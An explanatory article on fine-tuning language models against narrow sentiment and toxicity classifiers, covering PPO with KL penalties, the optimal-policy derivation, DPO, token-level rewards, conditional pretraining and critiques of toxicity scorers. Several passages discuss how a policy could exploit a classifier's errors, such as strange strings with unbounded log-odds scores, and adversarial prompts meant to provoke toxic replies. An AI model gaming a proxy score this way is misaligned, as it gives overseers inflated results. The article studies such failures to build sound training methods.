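# Using Narrow Classifiers as Reward Signals in Language Model Fine-Tuning

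## What a narrow classifier is and why researchers train against one

A narrow classifier is a model that scores a text on one attribute, such as how positive a film review is or how toxic a comment is. Researchers use these scores to fine-tune language models. The language model produces a text, the classifier scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that later texts score higher. Many papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, report experiments of this kind. Researchers usually care about the target property, which is the quality they want the text to have, as judged by people. The classifier's score is only a proxy for this property, and the classifier can disagree with people about a given text.

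### Language models, policies and rewards

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to many continuations, some far more probable than others.

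Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The researcher starts with two identical copies of the model and trains one, called the policy, while the other stays frozen as the reference model. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and gets a number, the reward, for each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a simpler version of this set-up for language models, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole reply counts as one action, and there is usually a single reward at the end. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, which is the average over prompts and over the replies the policy would give to them.

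Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for this. It draws a batch of prompts, samples a reply to each, and collects the rewards. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make replies with better-than-expected rewards more probable and the others less so, while limiting how far any one batch can move the policy, and repeats the process with a new batch. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran this loop for two million replies, 1,024 at a time on their simpler tasks. Most set-ups also subtract from the reward a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's.

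### From labelled texts to a probability

A classifier learns from labeled texts. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain a simple version, logistic regression, using a short review that calls a film hokey and second-rate but admits to enjoying it. The classifier represents the review as six numbers: 3 for the words on a positive list, 2 for the words on a negative list, 1 because the word "no" occurs, 3 for the first- and second-person pronouns, 0 because there is no exclamation mark, and 4.19 for the logarithm of the length. It multiplies each number by a weight (2.5 for positive words, −5.0 for negative ones), then adds the results and a small constant to get 0.833. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converts this sum to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

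During training, an algorithm compares the classifier's probabilities with the labels and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The sum that goes into the sigmoid is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the wanted class. Researchers have used both the probability and the log odds as rewards. The log odds can grow without limit, while the probability cannot exceed 1.

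A score can also track the thing it measures only loosely. Replacing one neutral word in that review with a word on the positive list raises the log odds by 2.5 and the probability from 0.70 to about 0.97, though a reader might see no change in the reviewer's opinion. Current classifiers are much less crude. They are usually pretrained networks such as BERT, fine-tuned on labelled texts, and they learn their own features instead of relying on a handwritten list. For two classes, the final step is still a weighted sum and a sigmoid.

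### Reward models trained on preferences

The main alternative is a preference-trained reward model, the scorer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. People see two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the best. The model gives each reply a number r, and training fits those numbers to the choices with a formula that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952:

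P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

If reply A scores 0.833 higher than reply B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.70, by the same sigmoid as before. According to Lambert, training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the collected choices. This produces large updates for pairs the model ranks the wrong way round and very small ones for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. A classifier's log odds, by contrast, have a meaningful zero, where both classes are equally probable.

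The two scorers are otherwise built in nearly the same way, with a small final layer on top of a pretrained network, but their labellers answered different questions. Labellers for a toxicity classifier decide whether a single comment is toxic, while people comparing replies decide which is better, a choice that mixes accuracy, tone, length and anything else that mattered to them. The resulting score is broader but vaguer. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 60 percent of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25 percent, and on sentiment they agreed with their hired labellers just 38 percent of the time.

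### From word overlap to learned scorers

Researchers used machine-computed rewards for text before they applied RLHF to language models. From about 2015, they trained translation systems on BLEU and summarisers on ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a system's output shares with a human-written reference. Open-ended conversation has no reference text, so dialogue researchers looked for scorers learned from data. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) took its sentiment reward from a network trained on Twitter to predict which of 64 emojis goes with a message. A hand-set weight on each emoji turned the prediction into one number.

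The same year, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to reduce toxicity in open-ended dialogue, and in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* they said they believed they were the first to do so. Their classifier was trained on data from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a public competition, according to *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Saleh and colleagues also explain why this work needs reinforcement learning. The language model generates text by sampling words at random, and gradients from the classifier cannot pass back through that step. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the classifier's score.

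Narrow classifiers are still common in research papers, but they did not become a standard stage in building commercial models. Lambert divides current practice into imitating example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Why researchers choose a classifier

Researchers train against a narrow classifier in large part because human labels take so much work to collect. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a companion post to the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, reports using 5,000 labels for simple stylistic tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. The best summaries required fresh labels during training, which came back roughly half an hour after the model produced each sample, and the team often discovered drops in label quality only after a run had ended. The labellers, who wanted to work fast, also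 favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy.

A researcher who uses a public classifier can skip all of this. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* documents a run in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to finish film reviews on a positive note, with a BERT sentiment classifier providing the reward. The run scored 256 reviews per round and took about two hours on a single graphics card. People did label the data used to train such classifiers, but usually earlier and for other reasons, as when shoppers give products star ratings.

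A frozen classifier also gives the same text the same score throughout training and in any laboratory, which makes it easier to compare two training methods fairly. But it cannot adapt. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which used 1 minus the toxicity score from Google Jigsaw's Perspective API as its reward, notes that this scorer was not trained on the policy's outputs. Researchers can retrain a preference model on fresh samples as the policy changes, but this requires more labels.

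For research on training methods, the main reason to use a classifier is that the experimenter knows the reward exactly. Researchers can score any text with a classifier, but they can only infer a human judge's standards from a sample of choices. Ziegler and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews, treated its log odds as the true reward, and simulated a person who always picks the continuation with the highest value. Training a reward model on 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices worked nearly as well as giving PPO the classifier directly. Because they knew the reward, they could also calculate the best possible policy at each distance from the reference model, which nobody can do for a panel of people, and measure how far short PPO fell.

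### Two uses of the same score

The classifier in that experiment stands in for a human judge, while in the dialogue work of Saleh and colleagues it represents something people want, fewer toxic replies. The code for these two uses can be identical, and papers do not always distinguish them.

Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* is a clear example of using a classifier to represent a goal, in this case text that people find less toxic. It rewards the policy with the output of a public hate-speech classifier, chosen "for simplicity", and proposes the method as an addition to human feedback. A better score is evidence that people would find the text less toxic, but the strength of that evidence depends on the classifier.

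When a classifier is used in place of a judge, its score is correct by definition. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model, uses a sentiment classifier as the ground truth for which text in each pair is better. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to judge its other tasks but not its film-review task, where the classifier's score already counts as correct. These experiments test whether a training method raises a given reward efficiently, so it doesn't matter whether readers would find the reviews more cheerful. In *IDRF* (2026), for example, the reward is the log-probability that a fashion review belongs to the one-star class. The task serves to test the algorithm, since there is little demand for generated one-star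 clothing reviews.

The confusion arises when a result from one use is applied to the other. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a new training method on the Hugging Face detoxification pipeline, with the hate-speech classifier as the reward. It presents this as reinforcement learning from human feedback, although no person rates a reply during that training. It does measure the final toxicity with separate classifiers, which is a better check than reusing the reward. But anyone who reads the result as evidence about human feedback has to assume that a hate-speech score behaves as human judgement would.

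Early evidence on that assumption is mixed. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compared human feedback with synthetic feedback computed from a known reward, using simulated robots. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient, depending on the task. It did better on one task, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. The gap looks larger with text. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, human raters preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to one trained directly on the review classifier, by 77 percent to 23. So the classifier was a mediocre guide to what people regard as positive, even though its scores had earlier been treated as correct by definition. Part of the gap may arise because the classifier was trained on product reviews, while the policy was continuing passages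 from books.

### A test with human raters: norm-violating text

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, used a classifier as a training goal and then asked people whether the goal had been met. They wanted to reduce text describing behaviour that breaks social norms, from rudeness to murder. Their first classifier had learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic that supplies its own labels, because Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. They adapted this classifier to two story collections: plot points from popular fiction (Plotto) and science-fiction summaries. It transferred poorly to a third collection of short everyday stories (ROCstories), so they trained a new classifier on labels they collected themselves.

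The policy was the smallest GPT-2, first trained to imitate each collection. The classifier labelled each sentence the model produced as acceptable or unacceptable. Unacceptable sentences added a penalty proportional to the model's ordinary word-prediction loss, which also stayed in the total to keep the text from breaking down into fragments. To see whether the method depended on this particular classifier, the researchers repeated the experiment with classifiers for toxicity and negative sentiment. For each, they prepared two starting models, one trained to imitate only bad examples and the other an even mixture of good and bad. At least three crowd workers labelled each output sentence, and the majority label counted.

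| Material the model imitated | Unwanted text by classifier, before and after | Unwanted text by human raters, before and after | Relative cut by classifier / by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 64% → 26% | 58% → 23% | 59% / 61% |
| Plotto | 81% → 59% | 73% → 53% | 27% / 27% |
| Science fiction | 35% → 16% | 27% → 18% | 55% / 31% |
| Toxic comments only | 59% → 28% | 57% → 31% | 53% / 46% |
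| Mixed comments | 38% → 25% | 33% → 29% | 35% / 13% |
| Negative reviews only | 71% → 45% | 76% → 42% | 36% / 45% |
| Mixed reviews | 44% → 35% | 36% → 30% | 21% / 17% |

The main result is a 27 to 61 percent reduction in norm-violating text across the three story collections, which human raters confirmed. On science fiction, the reduction was 55 percent by the classifier's labels but 31 percent by human labels. On mixed comments, it was 35 percent by the classifier's labels and 13 percent by human labels. In both cases, checking the policy only with the classifier that trained it would have considerably overstated the gain. The ROCstories and Plotto figures are also each based on only about 50 sentences, and at that sample size the 20-point drop on Plotto is only about two standard errors.

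Before the reward training began, Peng and colleagues compared the classifiers' labels with human judgments. On sentences generated by GPT-2, the norm classifiers matched the human majority 81 to 90 percent of the time, somewhat below their accuracy on sentences from the original collections. Peng and colleagues note two limits, which are that the classifier receives each sentence without its context and that the norms it reflects are mainstream American. They also examined whether sentiment, for which labels are plentiful, could substitute for norms. On 600 science-fiction sentences, half of them machine-written, the sentiment and norm labels conflicted 47 percent of the time.

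## From a classifier's score to a training signal

Language models are usually trained on a classifier's score through reinforcement learning, with one score for each finished text. Suppose the prompt is "The film was" and a language model can continue it in only three ways. The reference model writes "long" 70 percent of the time, "fun" 29 percent of the time and "a masterpiece" 1 percent of the time. A sentiment classifier gives these continuations log odds of 0, 2 and 6 that the review is positive, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998. Partway through training, the policy writes them 55, 40 and 5 percent of the time.

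### One training step

The training program draws the prompt and samples a continuation from the policy, say "fun". The classifier scores it 2. The program then compares how probable "fun" is under the policy and under the reference model, and deducts a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues write the resulting reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, r the classifier's score, π the policy and ρ the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the penalty for "fun" is log(0.40/0.29) = 0.32, which leaves a reward of 1.68. "A masterpiece" has become five times as probable, so its penalty is 1.61 and its reward is 4.39. "Long" has become less probable, so its penalty is negative and its reward rises from 0 to 0.24. The average penalty over the policy's samples is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference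 model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

PPO compares each reward with the expected average for the prompt, here 1.02, so it makes "fun" and "a masterpiece" more probable and "long" less probable. A clipping rule keeps the change small. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) write this rule in terms of the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. Once the ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token with a better result than expected, or falls below 1 − ε for one with a worse result, moving the probability further in that direction doesn't improve the training objective. Ziegler and colleagues trained on each batch four times before sampling a new one.

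The log ratio for a whole text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so most programs apply the penalty at each token and add the classifier's score at the last one. Researchers use the penalty to preserve fluency and diversity, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025).

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they instead set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2 percent per batch. The controller raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below.

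### The policy that training aims for

The penalised reward has a single best policy, and a short calculation finds it. If one continuation earned a higher R than another, the policy could gain by shifting probability towards it. At the optimum, then, every continuation must earn the same R. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives this formally. For a given prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

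where both sums run over all possible texts y. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σ π(y|x) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero gives

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) − β + λ = 0

The first two terms are R. Since β and λ are the same for every text, R must be too. Solving for π gives the optimal policy:

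π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The denominator Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all texts y, so the probabilities add up to 1. Each text's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divided by Z(x).

With log odds as the reward and β = 1, the three continuations get weights of 0.70, 2.14 and 4.03. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 10 percent for "long", 31 percent for "fun" and 59 percent for "a masterpiece". With these probabilities, each continuation has R = 1.928. A policy that always wrote "a masterpiece" would have a higher average score, but only 6 − log(100) = 1.395 after the penalty. *PoEM* (2026) shows that any policy falls short of the best J by β times the KL divergence from that policy to the optimal one, which here is 0.533.

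Without the penalty, the best policy would be to always write "a masterpiece". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this collapse would happen even if the score captured people's preferences perfectly. Maximising the score alone would produce a model that writes only the highest-scoring text, which nobody wants. With an imperfect classifier, that text may also be gibberish.

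Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because it degenerates without the penalty, while methods outside reinforcement learning that pull the policy towards a target distribution work well. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since PPO with the penalty pursues the same target. They concede that their account does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

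The more useful part of their argument separates two kinds of failure. The target distribution can be wrong because the classifier gives high scores to bad texts, or the training algorithm can fail to reach the target. A low score after training suggests the algorithm didn't reach the target, but a high score doesn't show that the target was good.

### Probability or log odds

A researcher has to decide which version of the classifier's output to use as r, and the choice changes the target a great deal.

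| Continuation | Reference model | Optimum: log odds, β = 1 | Optimum: log odds, β = 2 | Optimum: probability, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 70% | 10% | 41% | 61% |
| "fun" | 29% | 31% | 47% | 37% |
| "a masterpiece" | 1% | 59% | 12% | 1% |

Doubling β strengthens the penalty, so the optimal policy stays closer to the reference model. Switching from log odds to probability has an even larger effect on "a masterpiece", which then gains almost nothing. Its log odds are 4 higher than those of "fun", but its probability is only 0.12 higher because the sigmoid flattens near 1.

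There is also a limit on how much the optimal policy can favour any one text. Z(x) is a weighted average of exp(r/β), so it cannot be smaller than exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest possible score. It follows that

π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/β)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) assumes in its theoretical analysis, no text can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as it was under the reference model. This limit is about 2.72 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a bounded reward gives much less protection when the penalty is weak.

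Log odds have no maximum, so they give no such guarantee. Suppose the classifier assigned log odds of 20 to a strange string that the reference model writes once in a hundred million times. At β = 1, that string would make up 41 percent of the optimal policy's output in the example. If the reward were the probability instead, the string would make up less than three in a hundred million outputs. A given network does have a highest score over texts of limited length, but nobody knows in advance what that score is or which text gets it.

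Log odds do have an advantage when the policy starts with very low scores. Raising a text's log odds from −6 to −5 adds 1 to a log-odds reward but raises the probability only from 0.002 to 0.007, a gain that even a small KL deduction can outweigh. Raising them from 0 to 1 also adds 1, but raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar weakness when the reward is the model's own probability of giving a known correct answer. The model learns nothing if that probability starts near zero.

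The two rewards still produce different policies when β is lowered. "A masterpiece" becomes as likely as "fun" when β falls to about 1.19 with log odds, or about 0.035 with probability. At those values, "long" makes up 18 percent of the output with log odds and 0.002 percent with probability. The log of the probability is a third option. At β = 1, its optimal policy exactly matches what a researcher would get by sampling from the reference model and keeping each text with a chance equal to the classifier's probability.

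The choice of bounded or unbounded rewards varies, sometimes within one paper. Cao and colleagues use an unbounded output for sentiment but 1 minus the Perspective API's score for toxicity. Their sentiment reward is the classifier's raw output for the positive class, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also uses for film reviews. This differs slightly from the log odds, which are the positive-class output minus the negative-class output. A text that raised both outputs equally would receive a higher reward with no change in its predicted probability of being positive.

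### How close PPO comes to the optimum

Calculating the optimum is easy for three continuations but usually impossible for real text. Ziegler and colleagues estimated it in their simulated sentiment task, where they knew the reward exactly. The policy was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had first adapted to BookCorpus, a collection of books. It received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and generated 24 more. The Amazon review classifier scored the excerpt and continuation together.

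Training on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices nearly matched direct access to the classifier. Each choice was between four continuations, so this required scoring 80,000 to 240,000 continuations. The policy wrote two million during training. Ziegler and colleagues held the KL divergence near 8 nats in these runs and used five random seeds for each setting. Early in training, PPO sometimes improved faster with the reward model trained on these choices than with the true reward.

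To estimate the optimum, they sampled a large number of continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below the best possible at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The classifier's score counted as correct by definition, so the gap came entirely from the algorithm. When the score is only a proxy, a better algorithm would also bring the policy closer to an optimum that includes the classifier's errors.

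The estimate takes too much computation as the policy moves further from the reference model. At 10 nats, a text written by the optimal policy is typically about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the reference model, so the reference model hardly ever produces such texts. PPO's reward kept rising in this region, but Ziegler and colleagues could no longer tell how much higher it might have been. ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes a reimplementation of the training procedure with learning curves nearly identical to those of the original code.

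### Rewards for parts of a text

When the text gets a single score at the end, PPO needs many samples to identify the words responsible for it. A review that opens with praise and ends with an insult gets one low score, and training initially makes both less probable. Several researchers have tried to speed up learning by scoring parts of the text separately.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* does this for toxicity with GPT-2 large. After each sentence, the Perspective API scores all the text generated so far. The sentence's reward is the previous score minus the new one, so a sentence that raises toxicity from 0.1 to 0.4 gets −0.3. The comparison run uses 1 minus the score of the whole text as its reward. Both runs generate at most 48 tokens per prompt.

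| Model | Highest toxicity score among four samples, averaged over prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2, and researchers use it as a rough guide to fluency, where lower is better. The sentence rewards did better on both measures and reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, but they require more calls to the classifier.

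The two rewards have the same optimum. When the sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score before the first sentence minus the score of the full text. This sum differs from the whole-text reward only by an amount that is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that such a difference leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So, with equal β and no discounting of later rewards, these gains must come from faster or more reliable learning. However, the toxicity figures come from the same API that supplied the reward, so they measure how well the policy learned to lower Perspective's scores, and only indirectly how toxic a reader would find the text.

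In *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) reward each token separately. They take the classifier's probability for the wanted class after each token, subtract its probability before that token, and pass the difference through a sigmoid. A token that leaves the probability unchanged receives 0.5. If the earlier words have already made a review clearly positive, another positive word gets little more than that. They justify the design with Bayes' rule, under which a token should become more probable to the extent that it raises the chance of the text having the wanted attribute. They also add noise to the rewards, because without it both accuracy and variety fell during training.

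Their policy turned negative prompts into positive text 69 percent of the time, against 43 percent for PPO with whole-text rewards. On prompts from a standard toxicity test, the highest toxicity score among 25 samples averaged 0.206, against 0.288 for PPO and 0.527 for the untrained model. These scores came from Perspective and the reward from a different classifier, which makes the result more convincing than if the reward classifier had also scored the samples. PPO differed from their method in several ways besides the size of the scored unit, so the cleaner comparison is with their own variant that used sentence-level rewards and the same noise procedure. That variant learned much more slowly.

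The update in this method credits each token only with its own reward. A word that sets up a later compliment is not rewarded for doing so unless the classifier's probability already rises at that word. Classifiers also have to score unfinished sentences, which they rarely see in training. Li and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers did about as well as ones trained specially on fragments.

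Cao and colleagues keep the classifier's score at the end and get the extra rewards from a second language model. In the sentiment task, GPT-3.5 marks the positive and negative passages in the policy's text. Tokens in positive passages get a reward of 1 and those in negative passages get −1, with a weight of 0.2 relative to the classifier's score. The trained model continued negative prompts positively 59 percent of the time, compared with the same 43 percent for PPO. They took the PPO figure from earlier papers, but their own learning curves also rise faster than PPO's.

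Here the extra rewards change the training target because they do not cancel when added up, so the policy learns to maximize a mixture of the classifier's score and GPT-3.5's rewards. In the toxicity experiment, GPT-3.5's rewards alone outperformed the classifier's score, so part of the gain may come from GPT-3.5 being a better judge.

Giving a reward at every step can also remove the bound on how far the optimal policy departs from the reference model. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example with two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, where the reference policy picks each half the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy picks the rewarded action 73 percent of the time. Picking it 20 times in a row is then about 2,000 times as probable as under the reference policy, although no single reward exceeds 1. The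 bound depends on the range of the total reward, which grows with the number of steps unless the step rewards cancel out, as the Perspective differences do.

### Turning scores into preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts. The researcher samples these pairs before training, so DPO doesn't need PPO's cycle of sampling and scoring. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested the method on film reviews, using texts generated by a GPT-2 large model that had already been trained to write them. The better text in each pair was the one that a sentiment classifier gave a higher probability of being positive.

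The method follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to calculate, since it is a sum over all possible texts. But the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

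L = −E[log sigmoid(β log(π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)))]

Here y_w is the winning text, y_l is the losing one, and E is the average over all pairs. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If the policy then doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss falls to 0.223 with β = 1 but only to 0.626 with β = 0.1. A small β therefore leaves more loss to remove by moving further from the reference model. Each training step gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order, and without this weighting the policy could degenerate.

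Turning scores into pairs discards the size of the difference between them. A pair with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 produces the same label as one with 0.99 and 0.01. The choice between probability and log odds no longer matters, because both put texts in the same order.

Always labeling the higher-scoring text as the winner also changes what β does. The policy can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between winner and loser, because no finite reward fits the labels exactly. How far the policy moves therefore depends less on β and more on the number of pairs and the length of training. To aim at the same optimum as PPO with log odds, the researcher would have to draw the winners at random, so that "a masterpiece" beat "fun" 98 percent of the time and "fun" beat "long" 88 percent of the time. Even with fixed winners, DPO reached higher rewards than PPO at every KL value in the film-review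 experiment, so the missing information did not prevent it from learning the task well.

### Using the score during pretraining

All these methods start with a language model already trained on a large body of text, including toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier earlier, during pretraining. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, mostly to see whether it is better to avoid learning a behaviour than to unlearn it later. To score toxicity, they used Detoxify, a public classifier trained on online comments.

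Conditional training, their most successful method, needs no reinforcement learning. Detoxify scores every sentence in the training data, and the program puts a "good" marker before sentences that score below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model then learns to predict the text and markers in the ordinary way. To get non-toxic text, the researcher starts the output with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score over 4,096 samples was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with standard pretraining. The conditionally trained model was also slightly more accurate on a reading test, but its samples were somewhat less varied.

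Conditional training also avoids one of the main risks of PPO. The classifier scores only text from the training data, so the model can't learn which new strings get undeservedly high scores. The classifier's ordinary mistakes still matter, because a toxic sentence it misses gets the "good" marker.

Korbak and colleagues also tried weighting each sentence's training loss by exp(r/β), the same factor as in the formula for the optimal policy. This lowered toxicity only slightly, with a greater loss of general ability. Because r is minus the toxicity probability, the bound applies here too, and at β = 1 the most toxic sentence still gets 37 percent of the weight of the cleanest one. But they tuned β, so a badly chosen value probably doesn't fully explain the weak result. Leaving out documents with poor scores worked much better and came close to conditional training on toxicity.

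To compare early and late use of the score, they took models trained normally on half or 90 percent of the data and used the classifier only for the remaining training. None of these models reached toxicity scores as low as conditional training from the start, and the gap was larger when less data remained. The comparison covers only supervised methods. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results were not competitive, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a well-tuned PPO run would have done.

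The advantage persisted when OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote prompts meant to provoke toxic replies. Over ten rounds of these attacks, the conditionally trained model's toxicity scores were up to ten times lower than the standard model's, though they kept rising from round to round with no sign of levelling off. Detoxify produced both these scores and the training markers, so its errors could make the improvement look larger than it was.

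*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gets a related effect without using a toxicity classifier in training. It labels each document with its source during pretraining, then prompts the model for text as if from English Wikipedia. This prompt lowered Detoxify scores for a standard model too, but lowered them more for the model trained with source labels. Because Detoxify was not used to train these models, its scores are a more independent check than in the experiments of Korbak and colleagues.

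## What sentiment and toxicity classifiers measure

To turn a concept such as toxicity into a reward score, developers define it, write instructions for annotators based on that definition, choose the texts to be labeled, train a model on the labels and decide how to scale its output. Each decision can make the score a less accurate measure of the concept.

The best-documented case is the Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers evaluated language models with it in 61 of these papers and filtered training text with it in 29. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues are highly critical of Perspective, but they caution that Jigsaw published much more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs, so the amount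 of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse.

### From a definition to a label

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition suits comment sections better than chatbot replies, which often have a single reader and no group discussion. The evidence that toxic comments drive people away is also mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same post can apparently drive some readers away and hold the attention of others, but a classifier gives it only one score.

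The definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, but the instructions for annotators require only one of these conditions. An annotator who finds swearing rude can therefore label "this film is fucking brilliant" as toxic, although nobody would leave over it. A courteous argument that some ethnic group should lose the vote can also be labelled toxic, because it is likely to make people leave. As a result, the classifier learns a broader category than the one described to its users.

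Perspective also scores threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity. Jigsaw gives each a one-sentence definition but doesn't explain how they relate to toxicity as a whole. Most later work uses only the general toxicity score, and researchers have used it to measure hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models, which are different things. Hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion, can be polite, and much rude language doesn't target anyone's identity.

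### Annotators and training texts

People disagree about toxicity in systematic ways. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues) surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw) grouped annotators by self-described identity. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity. A single toxicity label hides these differences. Jigsaw has not documented who labelled Perspective's training data, so outsiders can measure Perspective's biases but can't trace them to particular annotators, instructions or texts.

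The choice of training texts can cause errors even when every label is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined an early Jigsaw classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, about 9.6 percent, a comment containing the word had a 58 percent chance of being toxic (0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005). The classifier had learned a real pattern in the data and applied it to a sentence that wasn't toxic.

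Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the uses of identity terms. They then tested the classifier on template sentences such as "I am <identity>" and "I hate all <identity>". On these sentences, AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

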